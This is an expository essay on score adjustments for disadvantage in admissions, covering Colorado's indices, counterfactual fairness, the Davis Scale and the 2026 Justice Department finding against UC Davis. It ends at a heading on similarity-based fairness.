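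The Disadvantage Index measures how far circumstances reduce an applicant's chance of going to a four-year college. The university estimates that chance twice, once with the applicant's own circumstances and once with those of a typical applicant, whose parents have degrees and earn at least $100,000. Both estimates use the applicant's real grades and test scores. For James, another example applicant, the estimates are 39.1 and 63.6 percent, so his index is −24.5 percentage points. An index below −19 counts as severe disadvantage. James's grades and scores are about what his background predicts, so he gains nothing from the first index. The university still wanted to recognise him for the experience he would bring, which is a different purpose from correcting his score.

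Either extraordinary overachievement or severe disadvantage counted as a "primary" factor in admission, and so did a milder degree of both. Minority status was only a "secondary" factor. Gaertner and Hart estimate that, with grades and scores held constant, a primary factor made admission 5.7 times as likely and minority status made it 1.4 times as likely. These must be odds ratios, since about three quarters of applicants were admitted.

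The university ran two experiments. In 2009, admissions officers reviewed 478 applications a second time, using the indices but without seeing applicants' race. These decisions were unofficial, which may have made the officers more generous. In 2010, the university randomly assigned borderline applications to a review that considered race or to one that considered both race and the indices. These decisions counted. The table shows the share admitted.

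| Applicants | 2009, race | 2009, indices | 2010, race | 2010, race and indices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Low income or no parent with a degree | 72% | 81% | 49% | 58% |
| Low income and no parent with a degree | 63% | 83% | 44% | 57% |
| Black, Latino and Native American | 56% | 65% | 45% | 62% |

Gaertner and Hart conclude that considering class can help to maintain racial diversity, contrary to most earlier research. But their 2009 figures cover only 48 minority applicants, and they compared a large preference for class with a small one for race. They acknowledge that the size of the boost explains much of the result. The 2010 increase also occurred partly because the officers could see applicants' race, even though the indices contain no information about it. Being identified by an index multiplied a minority applicant's odds by 4.9 and anyone else's by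 only 1.9.

### How the Colorado students were expected to do

The 2009 experiment admitted nobody, so Gaertner and Hart (2015) estimated in *From Access to Success* how students admitted through class-based review would do. They took the 19 applicants whom an index had identified and only the class-based review would have admitted. They then looked for similar students among those who enrolled since 2011, when the indices came into use, and those who enrolled between 2000 and 2003, early enough to have graduated.

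| Identified by | First-year grade average, recent students | Returned for second year, recent students | Graduated within six years, earlier students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overachievement only | 2.77 | 80.6% | 70.0% |
| Disadvantage only | 2.44 | 71.0% | 42.6% |
| Either or both | 2.52 | 75.7% | 52.9% |
| Comparison: all other students | 2.88 | 83.4% | 66.0% |

The 70 percent graduation rate gives only limited support for crediting residuals because it comes from students matched to just four overachieving applicants. The university had not calculated an Overachievement Index for these earlier students. Gaertner and Hart matched them on family income, parental education and the college grades predicted by their high-school records. Three of the four overachievers had predicted grades in the upper half of the range, while all ten applicants identified only by disadvantage were in the lower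 half. The difference in graduation rates may therefore reflect differences in high-school records.

The recent students are a better test because the match did use the indices. Those identified only by overachievement did slightly worse than their classmates. That is a respectable result for students the university would probably have rejected otherwise, but it is not evidence that a high residual predicts better performance than the raw record does. Showing that would require comparing students with the same raw scores and different residuals.

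### Counterfactual fairness

A residual compares a student with other people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, ask instead how the same person would have been treated as a member of a different group. A prediction is counterfactually fair if it would have been the same. Formally, for a person with characteristics x in group g, and for every other group g′ and every possible prediction y,

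P(Ŷ(G←g, U) = y | X = x, G = g) = P(Ŷ(G←g′, U) = y | X = x, G = g)

Ŷ is the prediction, and U stands for unobserved background traits that group membership does not cause. The arrow means setting the group to a given value and letting everything it affects change too. Calculating the result requires a causal model, which is a set of equations describing what causes what. One infers U from the person's record, changes the group in the equations, and then recalculates the rest of the record and the prediction.

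In the running example, suppose scores are 1100 + 150u in A and 1000 + 120u in B, where u has the same distribution in both groups. Jo's score of 1160 in B implies u = 1.33, so her score would be 1300 if her group were changed to A, the same as under within-group norming. A college that based its decisions only on u would treat her the same way whichever group she was in.

The result depends mostly on the equations, and data cannot fully test them. If the equation for B were 1000 − 120u, each group's scores would look exactly the same as before, but Jo's score in A would be 900. Nobody would believe that equation, but the scores alone give no reason to reject it. Kusner and colleagues say that such assumptions are generally unfalsifiable, even with experimental data on every variable.

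They set out three levels of assumption, each stronger than the last:

1. Use only observed facts that group membership does not affect. This needs the least causal knowledge, but there may be no such facts.
2. Assume a hidden trait, such as knowledge, that influences the observed scores, and estimate it from them.
3. Assume that each score is exactly the sum of a group effect and an individual remainder, and use the remainders.

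The third level is a residual method with a causal interpretation. Kusner and colleagues tried it on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from college grades and scores on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They believed that race and sex affected every academic measure, so the first level left them no measures to use as predictors. For the third level, they predicted college grades and LSAT scores from race and sex, then used the residuals to predict first-year grades. The table gives the root-mean-square error, a measure of how far predictions typically miss.

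| Information used | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| College grades, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| College grades and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Estimated knowledge (level 2) | 0.929 |
| Residuals (level 3) | 0.918 |

Predicting first-year grades from residuals gave an error about 5 percent larger than predicting them from all the variables. Kusner and colleagues think the grades are biased too, so the larger error is not simply accuracy given up for fairness.

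The level 2 model gives knowledge the same distribution in every group by assumption, which is a version of "we're all equal", so the method provides no evidence that the groups are equally able. Kusner and colleagues also assumed that this model was true when they checked the ordinary predictors for unfairness. Switching race in the simulated data changed the predictions, while switching sex barely changed them.

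A formula that leaves out race can still be counterfactually unfair. "Counterfactual Fairness" gives an example in which aggressive drivers like red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also like red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that looks only at the car overcharges them, while one that also knows their race can work out how strongly a red car indicates aggression and charge accordingly. A law school would likewise need each applicant's race to compute the residuals, which is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions.

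Later papers use the same law-school data to study different questions. *Lookahead Counterfactual Fairness* (2024) looks at people's outcomes after a decision, since equal predictions need not lead to equal outcomes. In its tests, the original method left the gap between a student's actual and counterfactual outcomes about as large as before, while a new method narrowed the gap but lost some accuracy. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) uses a kind of counterfactual that does not rely on an imagined intervention on race, and finds that this can change which models look fair.

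Other methods remove only some of the effects of race. Phenomenal World (2019) describes how they trace its influence through other attributes and keep the part that follows causal paths someone has judged fair. For example, a law school might remove the effect of poor schooling on LSAT scores but keep the effect of an applicant's choice of college subject. The school would have to decide which paths are fair, because the causal model cannot determine that.

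### Luck, hidden advantages and real skill

Whatever the regression leaves out ends up in the residual, including luck on the day. If a test has reliability r and circumstances explain a share R² of the variation in scores, then the share of the variation in residuals that is not luck is

(r − R²) / (1 − R²)

Colorado's SAT equation explains 19 percent of the variation in scores. With the reliability of 0.9 used earlier, the formula gives a reliability of 0.88 for the residuals, so the best estimate of Sandra's lasting lead over her predicted score is about 247 points, not 282. That would put her below the line for extraordinary overachievement. Adding more circumstances to the equation makes the comparison fairer but makes the residual a noisier measure of the individual. If the equation explained half the variation in scores, only 80 percent of the variation in residuals would reflect more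 than luck.

Unmeasured advantages are harder to correct for. A student whose parents earn little but whose grandparents pay for a tutor looks like an overachiever. Colorado knew which applicants had been in foster care, but the regression could not use this information because the national data did not include it. The share of a school's students who go on to college was in the national data but was not readily available for applicants. More data would help, but no college will measure everything that helped or hindered a student.

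The method can also discount real skill. Two applicants who score 1150 may be equally ready for calculus even if one beat her prediction by 200 points and the other only matched his. He had better teaching, but he still learned the mathematics. Ranking people by residuals alone would even put a student who scored 1000 with a prediction of 750 ahead of one who scored 1350 with a prediction of 1150. The Strivers project limited this problem by requiring a score of at least 1000, and Colorado limited it by also considering the raw record.

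A college that wants to reward potential, or effort in Roemer's sense, can reply that it intends to discount what good teaching added. This position is consistent, but the college cannot then also present the residual as a more accurate measure of readiness.

### Whether someone could be "the same person" with a different race

Several critics think that counterfactual fairness rests on a badly formed question. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, focus on modularity, the assumption that one can change one causal link in a model and leave the others as they were. They compare race and sex with being Catholic. Attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible are part of what Catholicism is, though a diagram might show them as its effects. If all Catholics gave them up, the word "Catholic" would mean something else, and being Catholic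 would probably affect people's lives differently.

They argue that the same is true of sex and race. A diagram in which sex causes people to choose certain subjects treats sex as a bodily trait separate from those choices. On their view, the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means socially. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, calls discrimination a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and judges an act. She concludes that detecting discrimination requires an account of what the social category is and a moral theory of how people in it should be treated.

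Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what a modeller changes when switching someone's race. If races don't exist, there is nothing to switch. If race is a social hierarchy, it is hard to separate from the history that produced it. A biological trait would be easy to switch in a model, but Kasirzadeh and Smart regard that view of race as scientifically outdated. They add that the result of the switch depends on which imagined worlds count as similar to ours, and that different choices can give contradictory results.

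Kasirzadeh and Smart unfairly describe the original proposal as supposing that everything else about the person stays the same. Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what race does not affect, so test scores and grades can change. Kasirzadeh and Smart make a better objection when they ask how anyone knows what race does not affect. The things it may affect include Jo's neighbourhood, school, friends and perhaps her ambitions. The longer that list gets, the less is left to identify the person in the other group as Jo.

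Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They say that changing race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. They also point to experiments that change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on identical job applications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) note that causal inference researchers now predominantly define the effect of race as the effect of perceived race.

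The reply about perception works much better for employers than for test scores, because a multiple-choice exam can be marked without knowing the student's race. A score adjustment is meant to undo the effects of years of schooling and treatment, and changing a name at the end would leave those effects in place. The reply about many specific changes is more useful, because a researcher can study what happens to scores when students get better schools or more money. But such studies measure the effects of schools or money, and it is not obvious that adding those effects together gives the effect of race.

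A college can avoid the dispute by saying only that Sandra scored 282 points above the prediction for students from similar backgrounds, without saying what she would have scored in different circumstances. That comparison is well defined, and Colorado needed nothing more to calculate its index. But the college then loses the most appealing reason for giving her the credit, which is that she would have earned those points herself if things had been fair.

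## Weighting scores by an index of disadvantage

A disadvantage index, unlike a residual, usually ignores the score and describes only the applicant's circumstances. The selector then decides how many points they are worth:

index = w₁ × (fact 1) + w₂ × (fact 2) + ...

adjusted score = raw score + k × index

Each fact is on a scale from 0 (least disadvantaged) to 100 (most disadvantaged), and the weights add up to 1. The adjustment adds k points to the score for each point of the index, so with k at 1.5, an applicant with an index of 60 gains 90 points. Unlike a fixed bonus, the adjustment can differ between two members of group B who went to very different schools, and it can help a poor applicant in group A.

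### Building the index

An index of disadvantage is limited by the data a selector can get. Steven et al. (2016) studied applicants to medical schools in the United Kingdom and found drawbacks in both common sources: measures based on postcode may mislead, and applicants can game individual measures such as a parent's occupation. A meta-analysis, *Socioeconomic and economic factors affecting access and progression in medical schools*, finds that applicants from deprived areas had 31 percent lower odds of selection, but that selection was most strongly linked to the economic status of parents and households. Colleges therefore often have to rely on unverified reports from applicants for the measures that matter most.

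The selector must then put unlike things on one scale. Income is often reported in bands, and a top band that starts at $75,000 puts a bus driver's family in the same group as a surgeon's. The same income also goes further in a small town than in San Francisco, and further in a family with one child than in a family with five.

Weights can change who gets in. Suppose two applicants, Jo and Lee, both have raw scores of 1160, and Lee is from group A. Jo's family has a middle income but her school was poor, while Lee's family is poor but sent Lee to a good school.

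| | Family income | Parental education | School |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jo | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Lee | 90 | 80 | 10 |

With k at 1.5 and a cutoff of 1250, three sets of weights give three different results.

| Weights | Jo's index | Jo's adjusted score | Lee's index | Lee's adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 60 | 1250 | 60 | 1250 |
| Income 60%, the others 20% each | 56 | 1244 | 72 | 1268 |
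| School 60%, the others 20% each | 72 | 1268 | 40 | 1220 |

The right weights depend on the purpose. A college that wants to make up for lost schooling should weight each circumstance by how much it lowers scores, which can be estimated from data. If the college wants to spread places more widely across society, the weights depend on a judgement about who should get those places, which data can't determine.

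Some designers set the weights using factor analysis, which estimates a hidden quantity that would explain why several variables rise and fall together. The variables that track this quantity most closely get the most weight. This works well if the variables are all imperfect measures of the same thing. But a circumstance that is weakly correlated with the others, such as caring for a sick parent, would get a low weight even if it does great harm. And if a designer includes five questions about money and one about schooling, the hidden quantity will mostly reflect money.

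Adding the facts together also assumes that different kinds of hardship are interchangeable and that their effects don't compound. But a bad school may do more damage to a child whose parents cannot help with homework.

Finally, the selector has to choose k. One approach is to look at how much average scores fall as the index rises and add back exactly that much:

k = −Cov(raw score, index) / Var(index)

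After this adjustment, the score is uncorrelated with the index, and applicants rank in the same order as they would by residuals from a regression of the score on the index. If k is twice as large, the correlation reverses, and the most disadvantaged applicants have the highest adjusted scores on average. A college may want that result, but it can't justify the second half of the adjustment as compensation for points lost to disadvantage.

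A college can also leave the score unadjusted and show the index beside it. Jo's file then shows a score of 1160 and an index of 60. Nobody can mistake an adjusted number for a test result, and a reader can consider factors the index leaves out. But the problem of choosing k remains, because each reader has to decide how much an index of 60 should count, and two readers may decide differently.

### Neighbourhood averages applied to individuals

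Many indices describe an applicant's neighbourhood rather than their family. Suppose a fifth of applicants live in poor neighbourhoods, and 40 percent of them are poor, compared with 10 percent of applicants who live elsewhere. If a college gives points to everyone from the poor neighbourhoods, 60 percent of the recipients are not poor, and half of all poor applicants get nothing because they live elsewhere.

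The real error could be larger, because the teenagers from a poor district who apply to a highly selective college probably come disproportionately from the district's better-off homes.

This is a serious problem if the college wants to know about family poverty, but it matters less if the college wants to know about the neighbourhood. A weak local school or a dangerous street affects children from comfortable homes too, so an area average is a reasonable measure of those harms. Addresses are also harder to misreport than incomes. But it is a mistake to use the average to measure neighbourhood conditions and then describe it as a fact about the applicant.

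### The College Board's dashboard

The best-known American index used only averages of this kind. In May 2019 news broke that the College Board was testing the Environmental Context Dashboard, which about 50 colleges had already tried. It gave each applicant an overall number from 1 to 100, where 50 was average and higher numbers meant greater disadvantage. The number combined data about the applicant's neighbourhood and high school, such as incomes, education levels and crime. It did not use race or anything about the applicant's own family. Colleges saw the number beside the applicant's unchanged SAT score, but applicants could not see it.

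Newspapers called the College Board's combined number an "adversity score", which made it sound like a measure of what a particular student had been through. The College Board dropped the number in August 2019. Its chief executive, David Coleman, conceded that a single score had been a mistake and had led people to think it described individuals.

The replacement, Landscape, gave separate figures for the school and the neighbourhood. Each still ran from 1 to 100 and summarised six indicators: college attendance, household structure, income, housing stability, education and crime. Landscape also showed how an applicant's test score compared with others at the same high school. Most of the information was the same, so the change was smaller than it looked. But admissions officers now had to decide how to weigh the school against the neighbourhood, and the College Board no longer appeared to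 be scoring each student's hardship.

Two studies tested whether information like this changes admissions decisions. In 2017, Michael Bastedo and Nicholas Bowman gave 311 admissions officers invented applications and randomly varied how much they learned about each applicant's high school. Officers given detailed information were about a quarter more likely to admit a poor applicant from a weak school. Bastedo and a larger group later had officers reread real applications from an earlier year, this time with the dashboard, and the officers became more likely to recommend applicants from disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods. The decisions in both studies had no consequences, which may have made officers more generous, as in Colorado's first experiment.

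Zachary Mabel and colleagues studied real admissions decisions at 43 colleges before and after the colleges adopted the tool. For applicants from the most disadvantaged schools and neighbourhoods, the chance of admission rose by about 5 percentage points in the first year. There was no clear overall increase in how many of these students enrolled, which is less surprising given that admitted students still have to pay the fees. The colleges had volunteered, and they may have been planning to admit more disadvantaged students anyway, so the tool may not have caused the whole increase in admissions. Several of the researchers also worked for the College Board. Still, the result fits the experiments, and 5 points is a plausible size for an effect that depends on busy people noticing a number.

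The College Board withdrew Landscape in September 2025. It cited changes in federal and state policy on how colleges use demographic and geographic information, and it stressed that the tool had never included data on race.

### The Davis Scale

The medical school of the University of California, Davis, built its index, now called the Davis Scale, from facts about individuals in the standard national application form. California voters had banned racial preferences at public universities in 1996 by passing Proposition 209. The school developed the scale after Mark Henderson took charge of admissions a decade later and began to change them.

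Henderson, Jerant and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationships among Self-Designated Disadvantage, Socioeconomic Disadvantage, and Academic Performance*, list its eight variables:

- whether the applicant received a waiver of the application fee
- whether the applicant spent childhood in an underserved area
- whether the family received public assistance
- family income, in four bands
- whether the applicant contributed to the family's income
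- whether the applicant had a need-based scholarship after high school
- the share of education costs that the family paid
- the parents' highest level of education, in four bands

They combined the answers by factor analysis and rescaled the result from 0 to 100. One factor accounted for about a third of the total variation in the eight variables and the next factor for almost none, which supports treating the variables as measures of one thing. But most of the variation in the answers is particular to each question, and the index discards much of it. At least six of the eight questions are mainly about money, and none is about the applicant's high school.

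Henderson and colleagues count a score of 20 or more as high disadvantage. They chose this cutoff because it best predicted which applicants would say on the form that they considered themselves disadvantaged. The exact cutoff matters little, because most people score below 15 or above 50. They also coded every missing answer as the most advantaged one. This protects the school against applicants who hide a high income, but it also codes applicants as advantaged when they skip questions they find humiliating. All the answers except the fee waiver are self-reported.

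Fenton, Fiscella and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Medical School Admissions Disparities in an Era of Legal Restrictions*, simulated admissions at a school that used such an index to adjust grades and test scores. They took the academic records and socioeconomic data of applicants to a public medical school in California from 2011 to 2013, adjusted the records for disadvantage, and offered imaginary places to the highest-ranked applicants. A slide from one of Henderson's talks, reproduced in a Justice Department letter, *United States' Title VI Inquiry Findings* (2026), gives figures for a class made up of the top 5 percent. About 22 percent of the applicants came from groups that are underrepresented in medicine. The MCAT, the medical school entrance exam, then had a maximum score of 45.

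| Adjustment | Underrepresented groups' share of the class | Average college grades | Average MCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 3.88 | 38.3 |
| Single | 15.3% | 3.87 | 37.8 |
| Double | 22.7% | 3.83 | 36 |

The paper's abstract omits these figures but gives the same overall result, that adjustment could eliminate the disparities "while maintaining academic readiness". On the slide, only the doubled adjustment eliminates the racial disparity. Neither the slide nor the abstract includes the formula, so it is unclear why the single adjustment is the size it is.

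The single adjustment raises the underrepresented groups' share by 4.6 percentage points and lowers the average MCAT score by 0.5, or about 0.11 for each percentage point gained. Doubling the adjustment raises the share by another 7.4 percentage points and lowers the average by another 1.8, or about 0.24 for each, more than twice the first rate. The final class is still very strong by ordinary standards, since students who actually enrolled at five University of California medical schools in those years averaged 32.8. But the real schools also considered interviews and many other factors, while the simulation used only adjusted grades and scores.

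Davis considers the index alongside grades and MCAT scores instead of adding it to them, but it still has a large effect. In *How Medical School Applicant Race, Ethnicity, and Socioeconomic Status Relate* (2015), Jerant, Fancher and colleagues analysed 7,964 applicants to Davis from 2011 to 2013. Among applicants with similar academic records, the odds of an interview were about six times as high for the most disadvantaged as for the least. Among those interviewed, the most disadvantaged had 3.3 times the odds of a recommendation to admit, although they did slightly worse in the interviews.

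### How disadvantaged students did at medical school

Henderson and colleagues followed 1,262 students who entered the five University of California medical schools, including Davis, between 2011 and 2013. They grouped the students by whether they had a high index and whether they had called themselves disadvantaged. The table shows their results on Step 1, a national licensing exam in basic science. The last two columns give the gap from students not disadvantaged on either measure.

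| Index | Called themselves disadvantaged | Students | Average MCAT | Average Step 1 | Gap, same school and year | Gap after full adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 222 | 29.4 | 219 | −16.3 | −1.7 |
| High | No | 64 | 33.8 | 232 | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Low | Yes | 53 | 29.4 | 218 | −19.1 | −7.5 |
| Low | No | 923 | 33.8 | 237 | | |

The passing score was 188 at first and 192 from 2014, so the average student in every group passed comfortably. But if scores in each group followed a bell curve, roughly 7 to 10 percent of students in the first row would have failed, compared with fewer than 1 percent in the last row. The disadvantaged groups also earned honours in fewer of their hospital placements.

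Henderson and colleagues conclude that, after adjustment for earlier academic results and background, students with a high index performed similarly to the comparison group. The models cannot show that the MCAT predicts equally well for rich and poor students, because they control for the index itself as well as for MCAT scores and college grades. Students in the first row typically scored above 90 on the index, and those in the last row below 3. The model therefore assigns part of the gap to the index before it compares the groups, and the 1.7 points are only the remainder.

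*Medical School Performance of Socioeconomically Disadvantaged and Underrepresented Minority Students* (2018), a study of Davis alone, is more informative. It finds lower Step 1 scores and fewer honours among students with greater disadvantage. According to Henderson and colleagues, this held even after adjusting for college grades and MCAT scores, so the MCAT overpredicted how well disadvantaged students would do, as the SAT did at the Ivy-Plus colleges. Belonging to an underrepresented group made no difference once the model included disadvantage.

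Selection could account for some of the overprediction, as it could for the SAT, because Davis gave disadvantaged applicants a large preference. But the evidence doesn't suggest that the MCAT understates how well disadvantaged applicants will do in medical school exams. Any case for using the index must therefore rest on other purposes, such as recognising potential or training doctors who will work in areas that have too few. Henderson and colleagues cite research showing that doctors from underrepresented groups are more likely to practise in those areas.

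### SFFA v. Harvard and the dispute over proxies

In June 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (SFFA) that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had discriminated unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The majority found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. It also found that the programmes counted race against some applicants, relied on racial stereotypes and had no clear end point. Applicants could still write about how race had affected their lives, and a university could give credit for the courage or ability this revealed. But universities could not use essays "or other means" to restore the practices the Court had forbidden.

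The phrase "other means" plainly covers a college that asks for a photograph and sorts applicants by skin colour. It is much less clear whether the phrase covers a college that gives points for poverty in the hope of producing a racially diverse class.

Students for Fair Admissions, which won the case, had itself proposed something similar. To show that Harvard did not need to consider race, it presented simulations in which the university gave poor applicants half the preference it gave athletes and ended preferences for the children of alumni, donors and staff. The racial make-up of the class stayed nearly the same. Justice Neil Gorsuch described this evidence in a concurring opinion. Richard Kahlenberg, one of the expert witnesses behind it, has argued for decades that colleges should give preferences by class instead of race. He maintains that such preferences are lawful, even when a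 college adopts them partly because it expects them to increase racial diversity.

Kahlenberg has some support from the courts. Thomas Jefferson High School, a selective public school in Virginia, replaced its entrance exam with a plan that reserved places for the best students at each middle school and gave credit for low family income. School officials had openly wanted more racial diversity. A federal appeals court upheld the plan in 2023. In February 2024 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, with two justices dissenting, which left the plan in place but did not settle the law.

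The Justice Department takes a stricter view. In July 2025 it issued guidance telling organisations that receive federal money that a neutral criterion becomes an unlawful proxy if they choose it because it correlates with race, or use it to favour a racial group. Its examples included recruiting in particular places because of their racial make-up and asking about "lived experience" as a way of assessing race. The guidance is the Department's interpretation of the law and does not bind courts. Read literally, it would forbid a college to prefer poor applicants only if the college did so because poverty correlates with race or to favour a racial group.

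### The finding against Davis

On June 10, 2026, the Department announced that the Davis medical school had violated Title VI, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bars racial discrimination by recipients of federal money. It accused the school of using the Davis Scale as a proxy for race. It also accused the school of considering race directly because the scale had not produced enough diversity.

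Most of the evidence about the scale concerns the intent behind it. In March 2023 the news site STAT quoted Henderson as saying "I'd call it class-based affirmative action". Henderson added that class overlaps heavily with race and "that's how we skirted the issue". Henderson's slides break down the scale's variables by race and show how the simulated adjustment changes the racial make-up of a class of students. The school tracked and advertised its share of students from underrepresented groups, which rose from 24 percent in 2011 to 58 percent in 2023. It also taught its methods to more than 25 other medical programmes. After the 2023 ruling, Henderson argued in an email against counting some Asian groups as underrepresented, saying that the school was getting too much attention and might become a target.

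These documents are damaging, but the Justice Department overstates what some of them show. It announced in a press release that the school's leaders had boasted about skirting the Supreme Court's ruling. Henderson's remark about skirting appeared more than three months before that ruling, when Davis had to get around Proposition 209. The scale is older still, since the simulation that introduced it used applications from 2011 to 2013. Davis could not have created it to evade a 2023 decision, although the school could have kept using it for that purpose.

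The Department's other evidence is statistical. In 2024 the school admitted 1.4 percent of white applicants and 7.96 percent of black and Hispanic applicants. The table shows average MCAT scores for admitted students. The exam has used a different scale since 2015, with a maximum of 528.

| Entering class | Black | Hispanic | Asian | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 506 | 509 | 514 | 515 |
| 2024 | 507 | 508 | 513 | 513 |
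| 2025 | 510 | 510 | 514 | 514 |

These gaps do not show that anyone considered race. A school that gives a strong preference to poor applicants will admit poor students with lower scores, and if more of them are black or Hispanic, the group averages will differ. Group averages can differ even when every applicant faces the same cutoff.

The gap in admission rates is harder to explain by class alone. Of the circumstances that Henderson broke down by race among the applicants of 2011 to 2013, coming from an underserved area differed most, and it was about 2.7 times as common in underrepresented groups as in others. A school that admitted only people from underserved areas, and treated them all alike, would therefore admit applicants from underrepresented groups at about 2.7 times the rate of others. In 2024, black and Hispanic applicants were admitted at 5.7 times the rate of white applicants.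 The comparison is rough, because the applicants were different and the most extreme scores on the whole index could be more unevenly spread between groups than any one of its parts. Davis also looked for what Henderson called "mission fit", which might favour applicants who speak Spanish or have worked in poor communities. Still, the Davis Scale alone probably did not produce a ratio as large as 5.7.

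A regression like the one Espenshade and colleagues used, with a measure of disadvantage added, would help separate the two accusations. If race made almost no difference to the odds of admission in that regression, the school treated equally disadvantaged applicants of different races alike, whatever result it hoped for. The Department had individual records for 2019 to 2025 and ran a regression on three years of them, but in its letter it gives no coefficients and does not mention a control for disadvantage. The 2015 study by Jerant, Fancher and colleagues did control for disadvantage. With disadvantage and academic record held constant, applicants from underrepresented groups had 1.14 times the odds of an interview and 1.08 times the odds of a recommendation to admit, and neither figure differed significantly from 1. This is good evidence that the school gave little direct weight to race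 in 2011 to 2013, but it comes from the school's own researchers and cannot show what happened ten years later.

UC Davis (2026) rejected the finding the same day. It called its admissions process "rigorous, individualized, and merit-based" and said it was committed to complying with federal and state law. It did not address specific documents or figures.

The Department's finding is an allegation presented with evidence, and no court has ruled on it. The Department said it would negotiate with the school and sue if talks failed. No lawsuit or settlement over Davis appears to have followed so far.

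The Department has reached similar conclusions about other medical schools. It announced findings against UCLA and Yale in May 2026, and *DOJ finds UC San Diego School of Medicine discriminates based on race* (Moore, 2026) reported another in July. By late September, the University of California, San Francisco, was the latest addition to Higher Ed Dive's running list, *The colleges facing DOJ accusations of racial discrimination in admissions* (2026). Madiba Dennie argues in Balls and Strikes' *Trump DOJ* (2026) that the administration treats the mere presence of students of colour at an elite school as proof of discrimination against white people. This is a fair criticism of comparisons of average scores, but it does not address Henderson's own words.

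A court may deal with UCLA first. Private groups, including Students for Fair Admissions, had already sued UCLA's David Geffen School of Medicine when the Justice Department asked to join them in January 2026. In its *Defendants' Response to the United States' Motion to Intervene* (2026), the school took no position on the request but objected that two federal agencies were investigating the same issue at once. According to Duke Law, the Department accuses UCLA of having "intentionally selected applicants based on their race". A ruling on that charge might not settle whether a college may use an index of disadvantage.

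### Correlation, intent and what the college would do anyway

People who call a variable a proxy for race may mean that it correlates with race, that the college chose it because of race, or that the college would have no use for it otherwise. These three definitions give different results for the Davis Scale.

Correlation is the easiest to measure. The next table uses the figures for 14,919 applicants from Henderson's slide. The last column, calculated from those figures, shows the share of people in each row who came from underrepresented groups.

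| Circumstance | Underrepresented groups | Other applicants | Underrepresented share of those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application fee waiver | 22.3% | 8.8% | 42% |
| Childhood in an underserved area | 27.8% | 10.4% | 43% |
| Family received assistance | 33.4% | 14.1% | 40% |
| Contributed to family income | 17.9% | 7.1% | 42% |
| Need-based scholarship | 39.8% | 19.6% | 36% |
| Parents with high school only | 12.7% | 4.7% | 43% |
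| Family income below $50,000 | 27.1% | 12.6% | 38% |
| MCAT below 26 | 32.5% | 14.8% | 38% |

The Department points out that each circumstance is two to three times as common in underrepresented groups. But most of the applicants in every row come from other groups, and each row leaves out most applicants from underrepresented groups. The correlation between each circumstance and group membership is only about 0.14 to 0.21. Family income would be a poor way to identify black and Hispanic applicants.

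A low MCAT score, in the last row, has a correlation of about 0.19, as strong as those for most of the circumstances. If correlation were enough to make a variable a proxy for race, the entrance exam would be one too, and a school could use almost no variables. The overlap also has causes that a college may reasonably care about. *Racial and Ethnic Differences in Barriers Faced* examines MCAT examinees and finds that differences in parents' education, money, opportunities and discrimination accounted for most or all of the gaps between black or Hispanic examinees and white ones in applying to and enrolling in medical school.

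Courts therefore usually ask about intent. In 1979, the Supreme Court considered a Massachusetts law that gave veterans preference for government jobs. Nearly all the veterans were men, so the correlation with sex was far stronger than any in the table. The Court upheld the law because the state had adopted it despite its effect on women, not in order to produce that effect.

On this test Davis looks much worse. Henderson plainly knew and welcomed the effect on racial diversity, and it was probably one reason for the scale. The legal significance of that is less certain. The Massachusetts case was about a policy meant to harm a group. A school that helps poor applicants of every race in order to get more black doctors has a racial goal but does not treat any applicant differently because of race. Kahlenberg and the appeals court in the Virginia case think that is allowed. The Department thinks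 the goal alone makes the method illegal.

Intent is also an awkward test because it depends on what people happened to say. Two schools could use the same eight variables with the same weights, and only the one whose admissions dean gave candid interviews would fail. Officials would quickly stop talking about race, and applicants would get the same decisions as before.

A more useful question may be whether the college would use the variable even if it had no effect on the racial make-up of the class. If every racial group in the applicant pool had the same mix of rich and poor, a college that cares about poverty would still use its index, while one that cares only about race would drop it. The Supreme Court has allowed a related defence since 1977, under which a public body with a partly racial motive can show that it would have made the same decision anyway.

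Davis has a reasonable case on this test. The share of its students from disadvantaged backgrounds rose from 28 percent in 2011 to 70 percent in 2023, a larger rise than for underrepresented groups. A school that wants doctors for poor areas would have a reason to prefer applicants from those areas, whatever their race. An index could also address income disparities within racial groups, since *Socioeconomic Diversity of the Matriculating US Medical Student Body* finds that students from high-income homes are overrepresented in every racial and ethnic group. On the other side, Henderson presented the scale largely as a means to racial diversity and measured its success that way.

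The same question applies to the size of the adjustment. A school could have good reasons to consider family income and still choose k by trying larger values until the class had the racial make-up it wanted. In the simulation, the doubled adjustment brings the underrepresented groups' share of the class up to their share of the applicants. If a school doubled the adjustment for that reason, half of it would be about race, even though every variable in the formula was about money, education or where someone grew up. Nothing in the Department's letter shows that Davis set its actual weights this way. To find out, a court would need to know which values the school tried and why it stopped where it did.

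## Adjusting the measure of similarity between people

The methods described so far change each person's number and then compare the new numbers. Dwork and colleagues instead start with a distance d(x, y) between any two applicants. This distance cannot be negative, it must be the same in both directions, and everyone is at distance 0 from themselves. A college could base it on grades, courses and test results rather than a single score, and could let the same gap in scores count for more or less depending on which groups the two people belong to.

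### A limit on unequal chances

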